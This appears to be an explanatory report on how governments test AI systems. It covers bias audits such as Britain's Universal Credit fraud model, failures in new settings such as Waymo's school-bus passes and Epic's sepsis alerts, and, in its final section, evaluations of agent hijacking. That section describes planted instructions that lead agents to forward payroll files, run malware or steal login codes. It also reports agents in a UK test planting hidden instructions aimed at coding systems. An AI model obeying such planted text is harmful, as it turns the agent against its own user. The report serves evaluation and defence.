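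Random errors in labelling people's groups make a gap between groups look smaller, so a company that guesses badly is more likely to have its tool pass. Suppose a tool selects 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another equally large one, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the software puts one person in five into the wrong group, each measured rate is a blend of the two true ones. The tester then measures 38 percent and 32 percent, a ratio of 0.84, and the tool passes.

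Guessing also limits which groups a company can check. It worked only for broad categories such as "Asian" and could not identify disabled people. The ICO suggested an optional survey of candidates after recruitment ends. This is more accurate for those who answer, though people who decline may differ from them.

One company in the audit sold a candidate search tool that an outside firm had tested for bias, but only on artificial data. The company also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity and let recruiters filter people in or out by those guesses. A test of the search results could have found no bias and still missed these filters, which were the most obvious way for a recruiter to discriminate.

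### A fraud model that refers some groups more often

The most detailed official figures on a benefit system come from the department that runs it, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The DWP pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and offers new claimants an advance while they wait for their first payment. A machine learning model scores requests for advances and refers the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay.

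The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups using requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. It measures how often the model referred each group and how often staff then refused payment, which the department counts as a correct referral. It divides each rate by that of a comparison group and calls a result "notable" if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25, a version of the four-fifths rule that works in both directions.

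| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Share of referrals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

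The model referred people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1 percent of the data, so that figure is unreliable. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying because the model referred them nearly three times as often, and the referrals were much less likely to be right.

The department checks whether a group's referral rate is consistent with how often those referrals are correct. It does not expect equal referral rates, because fraud is not spread evenly across types of claim. If the model refers a group more often and those referrals are also more often correct, the model may be finding more fraud in that group, so it is sensible not to rely on referral rates alone.

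But the department checks only whether the two figures fall on the same side of 1, which is too lenient. It counted the result for couples as "good" because both figures are below 1, even though the model referred couples almost as often as single people and the referrals of couples were about a quarter as likely to be correct. If half the referrals of single claimants were correct, only 12 percent of the referrals of couples would be.

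The nationality result is a real example of fairness measures conflicting. Referrals of British and foreign claimants were about equally likely to be correct, so the model treated the two groups alike on that measure. But it referred foreign claimants more than twice as often. Suppose it refers 10 of every 1,000 British requests and half of those are legitimate. Per 1,000 requests from each group, five honest British claimants would then face an extra check, compared with about 12 foreign ones.

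The department's measure of a correct referral is also questionable, because the analysis counts it as a success for the model when staff wrongly refuse an honest claimant. The department takes some precautions. Staff do not know the risk score or whether the model made the referral, and they also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. However, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions' entry in the government's register of algorithms, states that the model was trained on past decisions on advances. If staff were harsher on some groups in the past, the model could reproduce that bias, and a test that relies on similar decisions might not reveal it.

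The assessment covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the claimants referred had answered the department's optional questions about the others. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

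The department concluded there was minimal concern of discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. It argued that the model found fraud about three times as effectively as random checks, and that the median delay for people wrongly referred was one day. The short delay makes a wrong referral less serious, but the median doesn't show how long the longest delays were.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, later looked at the same model. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that confidential information from officials satisfied the authority that nationality "is not a risk factor", and it took no further action. But a model can treat foreign nationals differently without using nationality, because other details of a claim may be more common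 among them. The 2.27 figure covers all foreign nationals, so the gap for EU citizens could be smaller. Only a comparison of outcomes would show whether it is, even if nationality is not an input.

### Testing chatbots with paired prompts

Testers usually check a chatbot for bias with a paired-prompt test, because a chatbot has no selection rate unless someone uses it to select people. They write two prompts that differ in one detail and compare the answers. For example, a tester could ask a chatbot to assess the same rental application twice, signed once by Oliver and once by Mohammed. Because answers vary by chance, the tester has to repeat this many times with many applications.

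WinoBias, an early bias test that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, tests software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The mechanic thanked the nurse for waiting while she fixed the van," "she" refers to the mechanic, but software that relies on the stereotype that nurses are women may choose the nurse. WinoBias measures bias as the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs and sentences that go against them.

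The test isolates one cause cleanly, but it is a poor guide to how a modern chatbot treats people. Its sentences have been public for years, so a chatbot may have seen them in training. A model that resolves every pronoun correctly could also still write a weaker job reference for a woman. Newer tests use more realistic tasks, such as scoring CVs, but a low bias score on them can still mislead.

A person's school, dialect, address or career gap can also reveal who they are, and may influence the model more than their name does. A test that changes only the name holds these details constant, so it doesn't measure their effect. The British fraud model had a similar problem, as its results differed by nationality even though nationality was not an input.

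A chatbot can also pass the paired test while helping some readers less than others, for example by giving everyone the same advice in formal English.

The effect of a small difference in scores depends on how an organisation uses them. Suppose a model scores two sets of CVs, identical except for the names, at 70 and 69 on average. If most applicants score close to 70 and the employer rejects everyone below it, that one point could decide most of the outcomes. A government testing a hiring chatbot would therefore need to use the employer's own instructions and cut-off, then compare selection rates across groups of real applicants.

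### Is an unequal outcome a bias?

Paired prompts and impact ratios correspond to two ideas in US anti-discrimination law. A paired prompt detects something close to disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of an attribute such as race. An impact ratio measures disparate impact, which Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) describes as arising when a policy that looks neutral falls disproportionately on a protected group.

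The case for judging by impact is especially strong for software. A machine learning model has no intentions for a court to examine, and its developer may not know why it rejects someone. A regulator that looks only for deliberate discrimination would miss a tool that disadvantages Black applicants by using their postcodes. Regulators can also measure outcomes without access to the model's code, which companies often keep secret.

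The US government has turned against this standard. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact rules were constitutional. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the rules are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* summarises the main objection, which is that employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, and that this put pressure on them to discriminate by race to equalise those results.

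An employer could raise the invented hiring tool's impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.8 by setting a lower pass mark for group B. Two people with the same score could then get different results because of their group, which is disparate treatment. The employer could instead drop a criterion that does little to predict performance but excludes many people in group B. The ICO found recruitment companies doing something similar. With this change, everyone faces the same test, so the objection is much weaker, although a critic could still say that the employer changed the test for racial reasons.

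Former EEOC leaders rejected the opinion, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argued that the Supreme Court has enforced both parts of the law for many years without finding a conflict with the Constitution, and that the Justice Department relied heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. The courts have not yet settled the dispute.

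The four-fifths rule is losing its official status in US employment law. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the selection standards that contain it. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, because that liability is written into the Civil Rights Act. On the same day, the commission voted to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Without those reports, the government will find it harder to detect unequal outcomes.

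### Bias as political slant

The White House uses the word "bias" differently, to mean ideological slant. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry it out. The aim is "reliable outputs free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas", and the two principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies seeking federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models.

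There is a good case for testing whether a chatbot's answers favour one side. A chatbot could treat men and women, or Black and white users, alike and still mislead all of them about an election or a war. Neither an impact ratio nor a test with swapped names would reveal this. An agency that uses a model to summarise evidence for a minister or a general also has an interest in knowing whether the summaries are slanted.

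The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, has run a test of this kind on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, asking them 190 politically sensitive questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. The full evaluation, which also covered security, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

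One advantage of the test is that it looks for false claims rather than unwelcome opinions. Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing in June 1989, for example, and a model that denies this is wrong by any standard. But the ratio alone does not show how often either country's models repeated false claims.

Another limit is that CAISI tested only for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so the results could show that DeepSeek's models lean towards Beijing, but not that the US models are neutral. A model that repeated misleading American claims would have lost no points. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". His claim doesn't make the finding wrong, but it is a reason for someone outside the US government to repeat the test with a wider set of questions.

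Many political questions have no agreed correct answer, so testers can again use paired prompts, asking a model to argue first for one side and then for the other. In 2025 Anthropic published a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts, scored mainly by one of its own models. The test measures whether the model puts similar effort into both sides. Someone has to decide which disputes have two reasonable sides before writing the prompts. A tester who treats the safety of vaccines as an open question will mark down a model for being accurate.

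The executive order makes some of these decisions by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. This can conflict with the older meaning of bias. If a developer trained a model to stop assuming that engineers are men, the model would score better on a test like WinoBias, but an official who applied the order strictly might see the change as a social agenda.

In practice, companies decide much of what counts as bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the procurement guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that chooses its own questions and scoring can report a low figure for political bias without changing its model. An agency can compare that figure with another vendor's only if both ran the same test.

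## How can a government find out whether a system still works in a new setting?

A test result holds for the setting of the test. A CV-screening tool that works well at a bank may do badly at a shipyard, where different people apply and the work calls for different skills. This problem is usually called distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it processes in use. An attacker can cause a shift on purpose, but most shifts are unplanned, and testers can look for them without assuming an attacker.

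### What can change between one setting and another

The inputs may look different in a new setting. If a hospital buys a new scanner, software trained on the old one's images will receive sharper or brighter images of the same diseases. Testers can check for this fairly quickly by collecting images from the new scanner and asking doctors to label them.

The mix of cases may also differ in a new setting, even if each case looks familiar. Suppose an app flags 90 percent of dangerous moles and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. In a specialist clinic, 200 of every 1,000 moles might be dangerous. The app flags 180 of those and 80 harmless ones, so 69 percent of its warnings are right. Among the general public, perhaps 20 in 1,000 are dangerous. The app flags 18 of those and 98 harmless ones, so only 16 percent of its warnings are right. Its error rates are the same in both settings,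 but a doctor should trust its warnings much less outside the clinic.

Changes in the link between input and outcome are the hardest to detect. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient often pointed to a bacterial infection, but during the COVID-19 pandemic it often had a different cause. A tester has to collect new outcomes to detect such a change, because old records date from before it happened.

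If x is the input and y the outcome, a change of inputs alters P(x) but not P(y | x), the chance of each outcome given the input. A change in the mix of cases alters P(y) but not P(x | y). A changed link between input and outcome alters P(y | x). Moving a system to another city or hospital usually involves all three kinds of change.

### When accuracy falls although nothing has broken

Suppose an ambulance service uses software to pick out the address a caller gives. The software is right for 98 percent of calls from homes and 80 percent of calls from the roadside. If w is the share of calls from the roadside, its overall accuracy is:

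(1 − w) × 98% + w × 80%

| Share of roadside calls | Overall accuracy | Errors per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.2% | 38 |
| 30% | 92.6% | 74 |
| 50% | 89.0% | 110 |

If roadside calls grow from a tenth of the total to half, the overall error rate nearly triples, even though the software handles each kind of call as well as before. An official who saw only the overall rate might blame a recent update. The official could also miss an update that made the software worse at handling roadside calls, if few such calls came in that month.

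A useful test therefore reports the system's accuracy in each setting and each setting's share of use. A second ambulance service could then put its own share of roadside calls into the formula before buying the software. The calculation works only if that service's roadside calls resemble those in the test, and it omits any setting the testers didn't measure, such as calls from boats.

### Running the same test in several settings

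The simplest way to compare a system's accuracy across settings is to run the same test in each one and change as little else as possible. If testers play the same recorded calls over engine noise, rain and a poor phone line, any drop in accuracy comes from the added condition. Testers also need enough cases in each setting to keep the margin of error small. If measured accuracy is 80 percent, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 roadside calls and about 2.5 with 1,000.

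For language models, a setting can be a language or a culture. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise across nine countries and languages in which people tried to provoke biased answers from models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the exercise produced data for building new tests, which the Singaporean government is pursuing.

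Researchers can also build harder variants of a standard test. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main test of image recognition. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that image-recognition software tends to get wrong, and ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects in the original. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments track scores on the original and the variants together, to see whether robustness was improving as fast as ordinary accuracy.

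A buyer who looks only at a standard test score can miss large differences in how models perform in new settings. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models that both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet. The conventional one, trained on ImageNet itself, scored 37.7 percent on ImageNet-R and 2.7 percent on ImageNet-A. Their own model, CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, scored 88.9 and 77.1 percent.

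Both variants are now mainly of historical interest. Like WinoBias, they are public, so newer models may have trained on them. ImageNet-A also consists of photographs chosen because one older model failed on them, so it reveals more about that model's weaknesses than about those of later models.

### Tests on data that nobody has seen

A testbed with unpublished data avoids the risk that a model has already seen the answers. In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (2022), Huang proposed such a testbed for AI that US agencies buy to serve the public, but conceded that a standard scheme for every model and use would be extremely hard to create.

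In July 2026 NIST launched something related, the AI Technology Evaluation. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published, organisations can supply a private dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. As in its face recognition tests, NIST keeps the data from the developers and posts the scores. It hopes to reach hundreds of tests, but began with three, all of which involve interpreting images. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes them:

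- In the quantum dot test, the model looks at part of a measurement chart from a tiny semiconductor device and judges whether it shows one dot, two or none. There are 641 trials.
- In the genome test, the model looks at an image of a small region of the genome and decides whether software has identified all the listed variants correctly. There are 10,000 trials.
- In the public safety test, the model looks at three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency. There are 3,000 trials.

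So far, NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists scores for only one model, "Example Model 1", an open-source system released in autumn 2025. On the genome test, the average of its rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting was 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 that a model would score by always giving the same answer. Its public safety score of 0.069 is harder to interpret because the measure gives the two kinds of error different weights.

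These tests measure how well a model performs on one dataset, not how its accuracy changes from one dataset to another. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The programme could still show how well models work in a new setting if the test data came from that setting. For example, a fire service could supply video from its own cameras and learn which models work well on it. This would require developers to volunteer their models and the fire service to have enough labelled video.

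### Field tests with people

A private dataset still consists of questions that a tester wrote or chose. In a field test, people use the system in realistic conditions and testers study what happens. NIST tried this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, announced in 2024. Five organisations entered seven applications in the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each application was a chatbot for one of three tasks: discussing a TV series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, or planning a trip.

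These trivial-sounding tasks stand in for more serious ones. According to NIST's pilot report (2025), TV spoilers represent information a system should withhold, such as personal data or dangerous instructions. Meals represent personalisation, and travel represents the risk that a model confidently states something false.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. An engineer ran a fixed script of prompts, red teamers tried to get past the applications' restrictions, and field testers used them as ordinary customers might, then filled in a questionnaire. Specialists also read the conversations and marked problems such as missing or outdated information. NIST converted all this into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published an example for each task.

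| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each row covers a different model and task, so scores can only be compared within a row. The travel planner and the TV guide looked safer in the scripted test than in field testing, while the meal planner looked safer in field testing. NIST takes the highest of the three scores as an application's overall risk, so the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 is its score from the scripted test.

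That script had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The engineer asked for versions suited to a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease, and one that was "the more raw, the better". Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, offer three explanations for the gap. The model may have struggled with automated single questions, the script may not have resembled how people plan meals, or the field testers may have missed faults that the specialists caught. The third possibility is worrying because a person with a new allergy may not recognise an unsafe ingredient. The specialists rated the meal planner's field conversations as riskier than the testers did, at 3.56 against 2.03, but that is still well below 6.30, so missed faults can explain only part of the gap.

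The pilot is good evidence that a scripted test can mislead in either direction, but weak evidence about the three applications. It had only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and Greenberg and colleagues declined to rank the models because the scores did not yet account for uncertainty. The field testers were also asked to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, and people who are really planning one may ask different questions.

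NIST had scheduled a first full ARIA evaluation for spring 2025. Its later publications on ARIA include the pilot report, in November 2025, and a manual for planning similar evaluations, in September 2026. The *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not meant for oversight or certification, so even a full evaluation would not show a regulator whether to allow a product.

### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

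Road safety regulators have more experience of monitoring AI in new settings. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order recalls, and since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The rule applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it handed back control just before the crash. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital.

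The order gives NHTSA a steady supply of reports on real failures from every city where these vehicles drive. NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from these reports, because companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles covered, and the company that drives the most will tend to report the most crashes. The order also covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report that its driverless car narrowly missed a child.

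That gap mattered in the case of Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, citing a media report as the reason (Michigan Public, 2025). By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of its own. Cameras mounted on the buses recorded them (Education Week, 2026).

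Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have missed this fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. It refused the Austin school district's request to suspend service around schools. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and tested the software with Austin's school buses.

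The violations continued, reaching a total of 24 in Austin by 20 January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, has published preliminary findings on one of the violations in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

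On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils on a road in Austin. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

The software correctly stopped the car and sent a sensible query to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. A test of the software alone could have missed this failure, because the deployed system also included the remote staff, their screens and the time they had to reply. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus, which complicates the comparison with human drivers. Waymo may be right that its cars do better than people, but to check this, a regulator would need to know how many stopped buses each group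 met and how many it passed.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to decide whether the recall had fixed the fault. According to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026), the agency said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that the repair was complete. This is hard to reconcile with Austin's counts, which had already reached 19 by early December and rose by only five in the following weeks. NHTSA may be counting later incidents or a different set.

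Waymo replied that it has had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. School holidays are a distribution shift, so a driverless taxi that has driven safely all July meets a very different mix of cases in the first week of term.

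### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, offered them a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Epic reported in its documents that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, and guessing would give 0.5.

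*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the place where it was developed. The model's AUC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

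Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert setting the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed 67 percent of the cases, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition. Staff would have had to deal with thousands of false alarms to identify 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated in time.

The new setting may not explain all of the drop from Epic's figures. Epic had built the model around a definition of sepsis that relied on billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The company also objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital that bought the model to catch sepsis early needed to know how well it did that. In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic revised the model and recommended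 that hospitals train it on data from their own patients before using it.

The same model showed a clearer case of distribution shift during the pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent within weeks, as hospitals took in COVID-19 patients. Some of these patients were very ill, so not every extra alert was false. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

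University researchers, not a regulator, found these problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but it had not reviewed Epic's model. In 2022 the agency issued guidance that treated software for predicting sepsis as a device, and in April 2024 it authorised one such product, made by Prenosis.

The FDA has also begun to address how devices perform after authorisation. In December 2024 it issued final guidance on change plans, which let a company get planned updates approved in advance if it sets out how it will test each one. These plans cover changes a company makes to its software, so they would not have caught a decline in a model that stayed the same while the patients changed. Draft guidance in January 2025 encouraged companies to include a plan for monitoring performance in use. In September 2025 the agency asked the public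 how to detect and correct a decline in an AI device's performance in real hospitals, which shows that it still had no settled method four years after the Michigan study.

### What these sectors have that general-purpose models lack

In both cases, the system had a defined task. A car must stay stopped for a school bus whose lights are flashing, as Texas law requires. A sepsis model must flag patients who are developing sepsis. Testers could therefore tell what a correct result was in Atlanta, Austin or Michigan, and compare results across them.

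The same general-purpose model might be asked to draft a will and to explain a blood test, so nobody can list all the settings in which it ought to work. NIST had to invent three tasks before it could test anything in ARIA. Even then, failures were hard to recognise. In 111 of 741 answers on whether an application had broken its restrictions, specialists said they could not tell.

Failures also differ in how visible they are to other people. The cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations without Waymo's help. When a sepsis alert fails to appear, nobody in the ward sees anything unusual, so researchers had to study the hospital's records to count the missed cases. Bad advice from a chatbot usually leaves even less evidence, because one person reads it in private and may never learn it was wrong.

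Reporting duties are also stronger for cars and medical devices, though they worked less well in these cases than one might expect. NHTSA's order did not cover the school bus incidents because there was no crash. US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a doctor who treats sepsis late may not know that software should have given a warning. Existing reporting duties for general-purpose models mostly concern grave incidents, so they would not cover a chatbot that has become less accurate about housing benefit.

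A government can supply much of what is missing by testing a particular use of a model rather than the whole model. NIST has moved in this direction with an August draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), that would help organisations build their own tests in four stages instead of relying on one test for everyone.

Suppose a tax office has a chatbot for employees and wants to offer it to the self-employed. Before the launch, it could give the chatbot 1,000 past enquiries from self-employed people and compare its answers with those its experts finally gave. It would report accuracy separately for each common type of enquiry, and weight the results by how often each type arises. After the launch, experts could check a random sample of real conversations every month, including those in which nobody complained. This would require staff time and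 careful handling of private tax records.

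## How can a government test whether outsiders can turn an AI agent against its user?

Attackers sometimes deliberately change the conditions in which a system operates. AI agents are especially exposed to this because they act for a person, using tools such as an email account or a web browser. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails. One looks like a delivery notice but contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the payroll file to an outside address. If the agent follows that instruction, the sender has hijacked it. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means planting instructions in data that an agent reads so that it acts against its user.

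CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to the way most agents combine trusted instructions and task data into a single input. As a result, nothing firmly separates the user's instructions from a sentence in a stranger's email. Older software has had similar faults.

Hijacking is a failure of robustness, not misuse by the user. The police officer in Evansville misused a face search tool that worked as designed. The office worker makes a harmless request, such as "summarise my emails", and the agent fails because someone has tampered with what it reads. A filter that refuses harmful requests from users would not block this request.

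Criminals are already developing tools for these attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). The attacker may also be another AI. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), agents planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

### A simulated office with planted instructions

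CAISI, a US testing centre, has built a private hijacking test called HijackEval, described in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A model runs as an agent in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI plants an attacker's instructions in this data and checks whether the agent carries out all or part of the attacker's task. The test has four such tasks, and the instructions can be planted in an email, a calendar event or a document.

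The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack works. If planted instructions hijack an agent in 30 of 200 scenarios, the rate is 15 percent.

CAISI collected 31 attacks from public sources. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and route, it uses a development set of scenarios to find the strongest attack, then measures that attack's success rate on a separate test set. A real attacker would also try several attacks and use the best.

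Without separate data, luck would inflate the results. Suppose each of the 31 attacks has a true success rate of 10 percent, and CAISI tries each one on 20 scenarios. There is about a 75 percent chance that at least one attack will succeed five or more times, giving it an apparent success rate of at least 25 percent. On new scenarios, that attack would succeed only about 10 percent of the time.

A low attack success rate is useful only if the agent still does its job, since an agent that ignored every email would be very hard to hijack by email. AgentDojo, a public test from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, therefore measures both how often attacks succeed and how well the agent does its tasks. An agency without its own test could start with the version on Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, part of a British government collection of tests. Models may have trained on AgentDojo, as with other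 public tests, a problem HijackEval avoids because it is private.

### Why the attacks have to adapt

Testing an agent against a fixed list of attacks can make it look much safer than it is. In an experiment published in January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model, designing them on some of the user's tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The team had designed the new attacks for an office setting, but they also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings.

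That model is long out of date, but fixed lists of attacks still have the same problem. Developers can fix the weaknesses that known attacks exploit, but a real attacker can look for others.

HijackEval automates part of this search. Software generates attacks, tries them on the model and looks for stronger ones. After each attempt, CAISI records the success rate of the best attack so far. It runs the whole search five times because luck affects how quickly a good attack turns up. The results show roughly how much effort an attacker would need, which a single success rate cannot. CAISI has so far reported this adaptive test for only one attacker task and one route.

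Attackers can also repeat an attack, which raises their chance of succeeding at least once. An attack that works 1 percent of the time would succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts about 22 percent of the time. When CAISI repeated its attacks on the Claude agent 25 times, the average success rate across five attacker tasks rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had had a 57 percent chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost always have worked, so some of the attacks must have worked easily and others hardly ever.

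The average also combines tasks that differ in how much harm they could do. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, which often succeeded, was to download and run a malicious program that could let the attacker take over the user's computer. The most elaborate was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. It succeeded less often, but even a low success rate would be alarming. An official deciding whether to allow an agent would need to see the result for each task.

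### DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the centre to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 tests, 13 of which measured performance, included public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

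NIST reports that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on the US frontier models it tested. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives success rates for attacks meant to steal the security codes that people use to log in. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send the codes out in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the US models. Even 4 percent is a serious risk if an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

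GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did much better in July 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. CAISI found that none of the 31 public attacks ever hijacked it. In the adaptive test, it withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the US closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. In its summary, NIST wrote more cautiously that the model "appears potentially more robust". This caution is sensible because the adaptive result comes from a single task and route.

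Some of the gap between the US and Chinese models may come from differences in filters. CAISI tested the US models with the filters that their companies provide to the public, but it ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, as an organisation hosting them itself might.

CAISI did not test the online services of Z.ai or DeepSeek, and it warns that security results there may differ. A company can add its own protections or run the model with different settings. The findings are therefore more useful to an organisation that downloads one of these models than to someone who uses the company's app.

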